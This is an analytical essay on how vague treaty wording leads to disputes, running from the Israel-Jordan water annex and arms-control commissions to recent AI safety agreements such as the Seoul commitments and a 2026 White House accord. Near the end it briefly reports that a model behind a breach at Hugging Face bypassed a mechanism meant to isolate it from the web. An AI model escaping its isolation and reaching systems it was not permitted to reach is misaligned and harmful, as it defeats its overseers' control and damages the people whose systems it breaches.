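Many vague clauses never cause a dispute because no event forces the parties to choose between readings. But in the 1994 water agreement between Israel and Jordan, one open clause caused a quarrel within three years, and a separate gap caused another in the first severe drought.

### What Israel and Jordan left open

Water was the last and most contentious issue in the peace treaty that Israel and Jordan signed on 26 October 1994, according to Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*. Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its rights to what it said was 200 million cubic metres of water a year from the Jordan River, half of that from the Sea of Galilee. Israel feared that Jordan would ask for more as its needs grew. The negotiators settled on "rightful allocations",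 which sounds like a recognition of rights but refers only to the quantities in the treaty's water annex. Israel also refused to name the lake in the treaty, arguing that Jordan does not border it. The annex therefore says that Israel supplies water from the Jordan River "directly upstream from Deganya gates", which in practice means the lower end of the lake.

*Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008) found that negotiators of the Israeli-Jordanian water agreement left several points open on purpose because the two sides were unequal in power, the future water supply was uncertain, and any concession touched on sovereignty. Some of the wording let each government present the treaty differently at home. Other gaps let them adjust the allocations in a crisis without renegotiating.

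The term "rightful allocations" seems to have caused little trouble later, probably because the annex gave figures for most of the allocations. The annex was much less exact about an extra 50 million cubic metres of drinkable water a year for Jordan. The treaty text, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Water for the Future* (1999), committed the two countries to "cooperate in finding sources" for this water and gave a Joint Water Committee, with three members from each side, one year to draw up a plan. It did not specify where the water would come from or who would pay for it.

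The annex also lacks a rule for sharing a shortage. On the Yarmouk, a tributary of the Jordan, Israel takes a fixed amount and Jordan gets the rest, so Jordan bears most of the loss in a dry year. On the Jordan River, Israel owes Jordan fixed deliveries, so Israel bears the loss. WaterWiki's *Water Conflict and Cooperation/Jordan River Basin Part II* suggests that trust was part of the reason for the omission. It is based on a case study by Munther Haddadin, who negotiated for Jordan, and Uri Shamir, who negotiated for Israel. Since 1979, experts from both sides had met at the Yarmouk and adjusted its flow with sandbags, and in drought years Israel had let Jordan take part of Israel's share. The negotiators thought that if this cooperation worked without peace, it should work even better with a peace treaty. Haddadin added a note that he saw no connection between those meetings and the later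 negotiations.

### The additional water and the drought

The committee missed its one-year deadline. Jordan wanted the additional water to come from the Sea of Galilee, but Israel replied that the agreement did not require this, that some of the sources had to be in Jordan's own territory, and that Jordan had to pay the full cost. At a summit in Aqaba on 8 May 1997, Israel agreed to supply 25 to 30 million cubic metres a year from the lake until a desalination plant was ready. More than twenty years later, Talozi, Altz-Stamm and colleagues (2019) reported in *What constitutes an equitable water share?* that Jordan was still receiving 25 million under this temporary arrangement, half the amount in the treaty.

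Then the winter rains of 1998–99 failed. *Israeli drought cuts off Jordan's water supply* (Cockburn, 1999) described the worst drought in fifty years, with rainfall in Israel at 40% of normal. By Cockburn's account, Israel owed Jordan 45 million cubic metres that year and told the Jordanian government it could send only 40% of this. According to *While Israel Reneges On Water Agreement With Jordan* (MEES, 1999), Israel said the two countries would share the deficit equally. Jordan rejected the cut outright.

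The two readings require the same deliveries in a normal year and move apart as the supply falls (in millions of cubic metres):

| Supply as a share of normal | Jordan's water if the amount is fixed | Jordan's water if both share the shortage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 45 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 45 | 31.5 | 13.5 |
| 40% | 45 | 18 | 27 |

Jordan had the better case on the text, because the annex gives quantities and makes no exception for drought. Israel could cite only a general promise of "mutual assistance in the alleviation of water shortages". Its claim to share the loss equally was also doubtful, since Cockburn reported that Israeli farmers had lost only a quarter of their supply.

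JTA (1999) reported that by late April the two governments had settled the matter without announcing any figures. Haddadin and Shamir describe Israel as backing down and delivering the full amount, whereas Talozi and colleagues cite research reporting that the Joint Water Committee agreed to temporary terms that changed both sides' allocations. Not announcing the figures may have made them easier for both governments to accept.

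### Why the cost can rise suddenly

In his other study, *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008), Fischhendler concluded that the harm from ambiguity is not linear. When politics and the water supply are both unstable, the parties come to see clarifying a clause as being about more than how much water each receives. Clarifying it is then far harder than it would have been earlier. Once a disagreement passes a threshold, it can become a conflict very quickly.

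The difference between the readings in the table grows steadily, so the drought alone doesn't explain a sudden jump, but Jordanian politics may. In the summer of 1998, bad water in western Amman helped bring down the government. By March 1999 Jordan had a new king, Abdullah, who needed to show that he could handle the shortage. A smaller delivery would have been an engineering problem in a calmer year, but in 1999 it tested both the king and the peace treaty.

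Fischhendler also found early signs that ambiguity is becoming destructive, and thinks watching for them is crucial. In the dispute over the additional water, officials could have noticed that the committee had missed its deadline, that each government was insisting on sources and payments the annex did not mention, and that ministers had taken over an argument the treaty had assigned to a technical committee. Officials had less warning of the dispute over the drought. Israel had met its obligations in 1998, so nobody had yet had to say what the fixed amounts meant in a dry year.

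A single agreement can't show how often a vague term turns into a dispute, or at what point it does. The drought, the new king and the missing rule coincided, and no neighbouring treaty with a clear drought rule was in force that winter for comparison. Precise figures can fail too. Talozi and colleagues quote two researchers who observed that treaties with strict allocations, based on a constant supply, last "only until the first drought". Israel and Jordan may have needed a rule for dry years more than exact wording elsewhere.

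The agreement also survived, and *Thirty Years of the Peace Agreement with Jordan* (Cohen, Winter and Shani, 2024) still called water cooperation a central pillar of relations between the two countries. Jordan's 1987 treaty with Syria over the Yarmouk has worked less well. The Jordan Times' *Transboundary water relations in post-conflict Syria* calls Jordan's entitlement ambiguous because it covers only the water released from one dam. Jordan blames the reduced flow on Syrian overuse and new dams upstream, while Syria blames climate change and Jordan's agreement with Israel. This supports Fischhendler's concern, but the two treaties are hardly independent cases because they involve the same river and the same droughts.

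### What comparisons of many treaties can show

Comparing how often vague and precise treaties lead to disputes might mislead researchers. Linos and Pegram warned that governments keep flexible language for controversial matters, and governments may also write vaguely where they already distrust each other. Suppose there are 100 treaties, 50 on easy subjects and 50 on hard ones, and that 10% of the easy treaties and 40% of the hard ones lead to disputes, whatever their wording. If states write 10 of the easy treaties and 40 of the hard ones vaguely, 34% of the vague treaties will end in disputes, against 16% of the precise ones. Vague treaties would lead to disputes about twice as often even though the wording had no effect.

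The bias can also run the other way. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote long, detailed treaties partly because they distrusted each other, so precision would look like a cause of quarrels. Precision is also hard to measure. Researchers have counted pages, asked students to grade the wording or searched for particular words, but none of these methods reliably separates a vague clause from a broad one.

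Linos and Pegram largely avoided this selection problem by studying the Paris Principles, which a few practitioners drafted in a couple of days. But they measured how far governments neglected their tasks, and neighbouring countries rarely start disputes over each other's human rights commissions.

In *Design and Change in Transboundary Freshwater Agreements*, De Bruyne, Fischhendler and Haftel (2020) found that most water treaties stay as they are. The main trigger for gradual amendment was the lack of a mechanism for resolving conflicts. Treaties with a fixed duration, or between states with a history of armed disputes, were more likely to be replaced. They recommend more specific treaties with procedures for changing the rules. Their study has the same selection problem, because states that expect trouble may be the ones that choose a fixed duration.

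*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) avoids the problem with an experiment that assigns the wording at random. Canfil recruited 450 law students and practising lawyers through a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They had to advise a government on whether a new satellite counted towards a treaty limit of 1,000 per country. Canfil varied the precision of the treaty, the novelty of the satellite's orbit and whether the client wanted permission to launch, producing eight versions of the task.

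Canfil expected vague terms to increase disagreement among the lawyers and general terms to reduce it. A park that banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885 would have had trouble applying the ban to the first motor cars a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered them, because almost everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle. In the experiment, the specific treaty referred to a "planetary barycenter" and the general one to a "gravitational centerpoint". The general term more easily covers a satellite whose path also depends on the Sun and the Moon.

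According to Canfil, general wording drew the lawyers in the experiment towards the same restrictive reading, even when the technology was new and the client wanted a permissive one. Some reasoned from the broad term itself, and others warned that the client would look like a violator. The imprecise treaty combined two general provisions with two vague ones to make agreement harder to reach. Because no group received vague wording alone, the experiment can't measure how much vagueness by itself divides lawyers. The lawyers also worked separately and had no rival government to answer.

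### A commission that could only persuade

If the parties can't foresee every case, they can at least arrange to meet when a new one comes up. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972 by creating the Standing Consultative Commission for the two SALT I agreements. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who brought diplomats, military officers and technical experts. They met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept their proceedings private.

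The commissioners could discuss suspected violations, exchange information, work out how to dismantle weapons and propose amendments. They had no neutral chair or casting vote, so they could decide something only if both governments agreed.

The commissioners still settled a good deal in the 1970s. In 1974 they adopted detailed procedures for dismantling launchers. Soviet officials complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. American officials complained that a Soviet air-defence radar had tracked long-range missiles during tests, and the tracking soon stopped. In 1978 the commissioners also repaired a vague term by adopting an agreed statement on the meaning of "in an ABM mode", which the ABM Treaty had left undefined.

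The commission became less effective in the 1980s, when the disputes became public. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes how the Reagan administration sharply politicised compliance disputes by using them to rebuild Western opposition to the Soviet Union. Podvig and Woolf add that the accusation about the Krasnoyarsk radar helped the administration answer critics of its own missile-defence programme. Once Washington had announced a violation, American commissioners could not easily accept a quiet compromise. The Soviet Union did as much damage by giving a false account of what it had built, which made private talks of little use.

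Later treaties set up similar commissions, with mixed results. START I prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a new type had to differ from the old one in ways inspectors could observe. In 2007 Russia tested what was essentially its Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have been a violation, possibly a militarily important one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of additional warheads. But the United States chose not to contest it. The START commission agreed that Russia would mark the launchers with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container to provide the observable difference. This avoided a dispute between the parties but sacrificed much of the rule's purpose.

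The commission under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) failed to resolve a dispute over a Russian cruise missile. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km but defined a cruise missile's range rather vaguely, and its inspections ended in 2001. The United States raised its concerns in 2013, but the commission did not meet formally about them until late 2016, and Washington did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. The two governments never agreed on the facts, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Podvig and Woolf conclude that commissions work best when both sides want to avoid a political dispute, which is also when they are least needed.

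Some commissions can adjust the quantities as well as discuss them. A 1944 treaty gives Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet (about 1.85 billion cubic metres) of Colorado River water a year, a figure based on unusually wet years. A joint American and Mexican commission changes the arrangements through agreements called minutes. Under Minute 319, agreed in 2012, Mexico accepted less water when reservoirs were low and the United States promised to deliver more when they were high. Israel and Jordan had no such rule in 1999 and had to negotiate one while the reservoirs were emptying.

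### Chemical weapons, old and new

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers unknown weapons through a broad definition. A chemical weapon includes any toxic chemical, unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities "consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is one whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Chlorine is therefore legal for purifying water but counts as a weapon when put in a shell. The types-and-quantities test gives inspectors something to examine besides a government's intentions, unlike the words "peaceful purposes" in the NPT.

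The convention's broad definition bans any new nerve agent made for use as a weapon. Canfil treats the novichok agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, as a case in which the convention failed to keep up, because members needed a formal change to extend its coverage. That is true only of the convention's lists of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and open to inspection. Members added novichoks to the lists only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury, but the broad definition already made it illegal to poison someone with a novichok, without any amendment.

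The permitted purposes caused more difficulty. They include "[l]aw enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" suggests that police may use some chemicals besides tear gas. Chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, can make people unconscious. In October 2002 Russian special forces released such chemicals into a Moscow theatre to end a siege. They freed the hostages, but 125 people died from the effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

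Nineteen years later, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, closed most of this gap. Their *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares that spraying these chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It relies on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that the dose in the air is uneven, people react differently and a rapid effect requires a strong dose, so the margin of safety can be very low. The decision does not cover other permitted purposes or other ways of giving the chemicals, and the advisers must keep the science under review.

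The decision passed on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against it. The American government's *Condition 10(C) Report* describes it as a US-led effort, partly in response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive use. The vote also followed a familiar division. OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records that Russia, China and Iran were among twelve states that voted against the organisation's budget and annual report at the same session.

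*Treating People Like Roaches*, a Law in Action blog post on the decision, points out that the ten opponents may not feel bound by it. They have some grounds for this, because the decision was not a statement agreed by all the parties. But the decision still isolates them, and a government that repeated the Moscow operation could no longer say that the convention's members had left the question open.

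### What drafters can build in at the start

Negotiators who can't agree on a definition can set a deadline for writing one. This is easy to accept because nobody has to give anything up on the day of signature. But the side that prefers the open wording has no reason to hurry, so the deadline can pass with nothing done, as it did with the plan for Jordan's additional water and the review of the plant clause in TRIPS.

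New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had a process for recognising "a new kind of strategic offensive arm", but its effect was limited, according to a Carnegie Endowment study. The study proposes that a future treaty count new kinds of weapon automatically and leave only the practical arrangements to negotiation. The state that built the weapon would then have the most to gain from finishing the talks. The proposal does not cover existing weapons that escape the limits because the two sides disagreed about them, so the rule would apply only where nobody yet knows who will lose from it.

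A technical annex lets officials update lists and measurements without reopening the whole treaty. But the annex can fall behind the technology, and a state that has developed something in secret will not propose adding it to the list. If changes need everyone's consent, that state can also block the addition after others find out about the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduced this problem by putting the ban in a general definition and using the lists mainly for inspections.

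Majority decisions remove the veto, but outvoted states may refuse to comply or may leave the treaty. Some states will not join if they fear that others could later redefine their obligations. Majority voting does not help in a bilateral treaty, where a majority requires both parties. It suits details on which a state can be outvoted without having to give up a weapon it considers essential.

An expiry date forces the parties to decide whether they still want the agreement, which gives an advantage to the party that can more easily do without it. In 2021 Israel and Jordan signed an additional water agreement, which The Week's *Hydro politics of the Jordan River* (2026) places at the centre of their latest dispute. Israel has reportedly refused to extend it. RUSI's *The Resource Politics of Cold Peace* describes this as using Jordan's water shortage for political leverage. The 1994 treaty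 has no such expiry date, and Israel still supplies water under it. Negotiators who set an expiry date also assume that the parties will be able to negotiate when it arrives. Washington and Moscow were unable to do so when New START expired in February 2026.

### "Disciplined ambiguity" after New START

Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution responded to the end of New START by proposing to give up binding limits for now. In *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, they argue that equal ceilings suited two rivals of similar strength but do not suit three. China had about 200 warheads in 2020, has about 600 today, and could have 1,000 by 2030. Washington will not let Russia and China each match its forces, and Moscow and Beijing will not accept a combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France.

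These conditions make a treaty difficult but arithmetically possible. If the limits were, hypothetically, 1,500 warheads each for the United States and Russia, 700 for China, and 500 for Britain and France together, China would not match the United States, and Russia and China together would have 2,200 warheads against 2,000 for the United States, Britain and France. But China would have to accept a lower limit than the United States and Russia, and all of them would have to let others verify their compliance.

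Nelson and O'Hanlon would replace ceilings with political benchmarks that discourage major expansion above current levels without prohibiting all growth. Governments would exchange data and declare what forces they intend to build. Monitors would check whether governments' conduct was consistent with those plans, without trying to verify exact numbers. Where inspections were impossible, analysts could use commercial satellite images and other open sources. The arrangement would include China, Britain and France, and perhaps later India, Pakistan and Israel. It would also cover shorter-range weapons and missile defences, and could begin with parallel declarations.

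They call this "disciplined ambiguity". It differs from constructive ambiguity because much of the uncertainty is about the forces themselves rather than the meaning of a text. Each state would reveal enough to calm its rivals' worst fears while keeping operational details secret. There would be no binding limits, so no government could accuse another of violating one.

Critics of Russia's record have reason to doubt such declarations. Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, written before the treaty expired, counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated under Vladimir Putin. A government that broke binding promises could also misstate its plans. Satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, even if they would catch a large lie, as Nelson and O'Hanlon might answer.

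Albertson (2026) agrees that numerical limits should not be the focus, but wants a new U.S.-Russian treaty built around inspections and information sharing. Inspectors could count warheads on selected missiles, as they did under New START. The disagreement is largely about what is possible. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and Nelson and O'Hanlon do not expect that intrusive inspections can be negotiated soon.

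The benchmarks would also do little to stop a government that wanted to expand. In the Geneva speech in which he accused China of a nuclear test, DiNanno said that the end of New START left the United States free to enlarge and diversify its forces, using warheads it holds in storage. The Cipher Brief's *After New START* puts the number of stored warheads at about 1,900. Under the proposal, the United States could declare such an expansion and carry it out without departing from its statement, while Russia and China planned their own increases in response.

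Much would depend on the wording of the benchmarks. If the five governments promised only to avoid "major" expansion, China could describe growth from 600 to 1,000 warheads as catching up, and the United States could call it a two-thirds increase. A declaration that China would have no more than 800 warheads by the end of 2028 would leave less to dispute, even if it were not binding and outsiders could only roughly estimate the total.

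## What do existing AI agreements leave open?

Most AI agreements work much like the arrangement Nelson and O'Hanlon want for nuclear forces. Governments or companies announce how they intend to behave, and it is hard for anyone to prove that they have done otherwise. The four main texts differ in who signed them and how firmly they commit the signatories, but each lets the party it is supposed to restrain decide its hardest question.

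| Text | Does it bind? | Main open wording | Who decides what it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, on states that ratify it, once it is in force | "Other appropriate measures" for companies; "national security interests" | Each state |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | No | "Human control"; "the decision" | Each government |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No | "Intolerable" risk | Each company |
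| White House accord (2026) | No | "Robust" controls; "unintended ways" | Mostly each company |

### A treaty with a choice built in

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states.

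Under Article 3, a state must apply the convention to its own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it has chosen and may amend the declaration at any time.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to reject job applicants. In a country that applies the main chapters, a rejected applicant should normally get enough information to contest the decision. A government that prefers other measures might instead write a voluntary code for employers and call that appropriate, and both governments could say they were complying.

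This is closer to an open choice than to a clause with two hidden readings, because the declarations make each state's choice public. Unlike the unilateral statements about Resolution 242, these declarations are compulsory and have legal effect. The word "appropriate" remains vague, and it also appears four times in Article 16, on managing risk. Even testing a system before its first use is required only "where appropriate".

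The choice came out of a dispute over private companies. In January 2024 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States was leading an attempt to exempt them and that the European Commission was resisting it. The result let both sides sign, and the European Commission (2025) later drafted a declaration committing the EU to apply the main chapters to companies through its own AI Act. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also traces the treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which states negotiated.

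Other evidence also suggests that the openness was deliberate. A December 2023 draft from the Council of Europe set out competing options in brackets, including several for a passage on privacy. One referred to rights "as applicable and conferred, for example, by" a 1981 data protection treaty, and those words remained in the final preamble. Because of "for example", a state that never joined the 1981 treaty can accept the sentence. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly acknowledged that the need to accommodate different legal and political traditions had produced general and abstract provisions. The Assembly still urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies.

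The security exemption is wider. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a blanket exemption. That slightly overstates it, since a state may still choose to apply the convention to its security services. But the text has no test for what counts as national security, so a government that uses software to score travellers at a border will decide for itself whether that is ordinary policing or a security measure.

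Other members might never hear of that decision. Article 24 requires each state to report what it does about public authorities and companies, but not what it has left out on security grounds. If two members disagree about the meaning of a clause, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or find some other peaceful means of settling the dispute. The conference of the parties can make recommendations on interpretation, but no court has automatic jurisdiction.

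The absence of disputes so far means very little, because no government can yet have missed a reporting deadline. Even if five states had ratified the convention on the day it opened, it would have entered into force on 1 January 2025, and their first reports would not be due until the end of 2026.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account of the meeting. They signed no agreement and set up no inspections or commission, so the commitment is purely political.

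Like the campaigners' phrase in the autonomous weapons talks, it leaves "control" undefined. But "the decision" leaves out more. A nuclear launch is the end of a sequence, and software could shape every part of it:

| Step | What software might do | 2024 statement | Earlier American pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge whether sensor data show an attack | Not clearly covered | Covered |
| Advice | Rank the targets and possible responses | Not clearly covered | Covered |
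| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Covered | Covered |
| Transmission | Authenticate the order and pass it to crews | Not clearly covered | Covered |

The earlier pledge, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, was to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Britain and France adopted similar language. "Critical" is vague too, but the pledge at least covers what happens before and after the decision.

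The difference would have mattered in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so replacing him with a program would arguably have been consistent with the Lima statement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the warning software wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would raise about 100 false alarms and detect about one real attack, so each alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being genuine. A president who knows this will hesitate, but one who has ten minutes to respond and is told only that the computer has confirmed an attack may not, even though a human makes the decision in both cases.

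"Decision" also leaves open when a human must decide. A leader could switch on a system that retaliates by itself if the capital is destroyed. That is a human decision to use nuclear weapons, made in advance, and a government could argue that it satisfies the statement.

No negotiating record is public, so it is unclear whether the two governments chose the narrow wording on purpose. The Americans, at least, knew what they were leaving out, because the broader version was public and an American official had urged China and Russia in May 2024 to match the pledge that Washington and its allies had made. But the sentence may have been the most that the two leaders could agree on in one meeting.

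No public accusation seems to have followed. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, and neither was known to want a machine to make the decision, so they gave up almost nothing by making the statement. It did establish that the two governments could discuss the subject, which had some value because China had long been reluctant to talk about its nuclear forces.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and the White House said they had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster. In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side would gain by striking first, a goal that could well include keeping software out of launch decisions. But the White House applied the phrase to the relationship as a whole, on the basis of "fairness and reciprocity". The phrase is too general to count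 as an AI commitment, and neither government could learn anything from it about warning systems.

### Companies that set their own limits

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, and others joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

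This is a strong promise, but it lets each company decide what is intolerable and whether its model has reached that point. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". It must explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, "if at all".

The companies filled these gaps in different ways. In its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a danger that other tools also create might not count. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2025 xAI set a precise but undemanding limit, requiring its models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK.

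The drafters clearly knew what they were leaving out, since they wrote into the text that companies should supply it. The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contained none, so this deadline too passed without a definition.

These commitments have led to accusations. The companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but several did not. xAI produced a draft that applied only to future models, promised a revised version within three months, and missed that deadline too. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, drew attention to the delay, and xAI published its framework in August.

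The accusation against Google depended more on the wording. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, published a short safety report about three weeks later, and added more detail after that. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its transparency promises. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Google had earlier described the March release as experimental.

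The parliamentarians' complaint was fair given the purpose of the commitments, because a safety report is most useful before millions of people have the model. Google also had a reasonable defence based on the wording, since the companies promised public transparency but set no date for reporting on each model and didn't say whether an experimental release counts. Nobody could rule on the dispute, so it ended without a finding.

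### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and the president of OpenAI, signed a one-page document with President Trump. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI in general (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

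The companies agreed to put robust internal controls on their models, assign an internal team to check them, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

One clause is ambiguous in the strict sense. The companies are to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If "in unintended ways" applies only to "access", the models must never hack anything. If it applies to both verbs, hacking is allowed when somebody intends it. A company that sells a model for testing its customers' security would need the second reading. The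 clause also doesn't specify whose intention matters. If a customer tells a model to break into a bank, the customer intends the break-in, but the developer and the bank do not.

The auditor's job also depends on intention. The Straits Times describes it as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, so a reckless design would pass if it worked as intended. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) had argued three months earlier that AI providers increasingly set the standards against which others measure them, and the accord closely fits that description.

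The accord also leaves unclear whether each company polices itself or the companies police one another. *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* (Tom's Hardware) quotes the document as making every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". But *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". The companies' representatives are supposed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might produce one common standard or leave six separate ones.

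There is good evidence that the light touch was intended. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the pact "deliberately light-touch" and points to its vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Basu also describes two rival accounts of the pact. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants slower development, stressed that it was only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety and treated the job as done. This is the accord's most familiar use of constructive ambiguity, because a supporter and an opponent of regulation can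 both endorse the same text.

Outside commentators are divided in the same way. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed a path towards self-regulation but noted unanswered questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

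### Dates for the auditors

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, and agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | The team's size and powers |
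| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How distant the dates on it can be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How high the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether the meeting has to take place |

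The companies accepted these dates only nine weeks after signing, whereas the WTO has spent decades reviewing its clause on plants. A small group with a powerful host can evidently tighten a text quickly when the new terms require little of its members. The dates are precise, but most apply to steps that a company can complete without making any model safer. For example, it could hire an auditor on 30 December and not agree on the scope of the audit until spring.

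A "minimum" usually means a standard that everyone must meet. Here each company needs only internal standards, so there could be six different minimums. If the companies' regular meetings produce a shared text, the word will begin to have a common meaning. Otherwise an auditor can report only that a company met the standard it wrote for itself.

By 6 December nobody could have missed a deadline, and nobody seems to have made an accusation under the accord. The incidents that led to it included a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed that a model behind the breach bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. A class action over the breach is under way in California, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a state law against unauthorised access to computers. They argue that the model's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

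### Newer texts ask for even less

Governments have not followed the Council of Europe's convention with anything stricter. At the February 2026 AI summit in India, they produced the New Delhi Declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks" in the passage MeriTalk quotes. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that the American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

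The AI Prosperity Compact followed on 2 September, during the American presidency of the G20. The G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) reproduces the text, which opens by stating that AI "promises to power a new era of industry" and could help small firms. These statements are forecasts, so a government can't violate them.

Another American arrangement may be more exact, but the administration kept it confidential. An executive order of 2 June led to this voluntary framework for the government to review the most advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Unlike with a vague agreement, the companies and the government may know exactly what they agreed, but nobody else can tell whether they are doing it.

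### Do few disputes mean that the wording works?

A defender of these texts could point out that four agreements involving rival governments and rival companies have produced only a handful of complaints, all about the Seoul commitments. That is a calm record compared with the disputes over the SS-19 and the Krasnoyarsk radar.

But weak agreements are also likely to cause few disputes, so a lack of disputes is by itself almost no evidence of whether an agreement works. Suppose a text that works well has a 90% chance of getting through its first two years without a serious dispute, and one that requires almost nothing has a 95% chance. Someone who initially thought the text was equally likely to be either kind should, after two years without a serious dispute, raise the probability that it is the weak kind only from 50% to about 51%.

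Complaints arose where the Seoul companies had promised something that outsiders could check, such as publishing a framework by the Paris summit or reporting on a model's safety. Nobody has accused a company of setting its threshold for intolerable risk in the wrong place, although that is the most important term in the document, because there is no agreed threshold to compare it with. The California plaintiffs also relied on a statute that courts can enforce. This suggests that the texts have led to few disputes mainly because they contain little that anyone can check or enforce.

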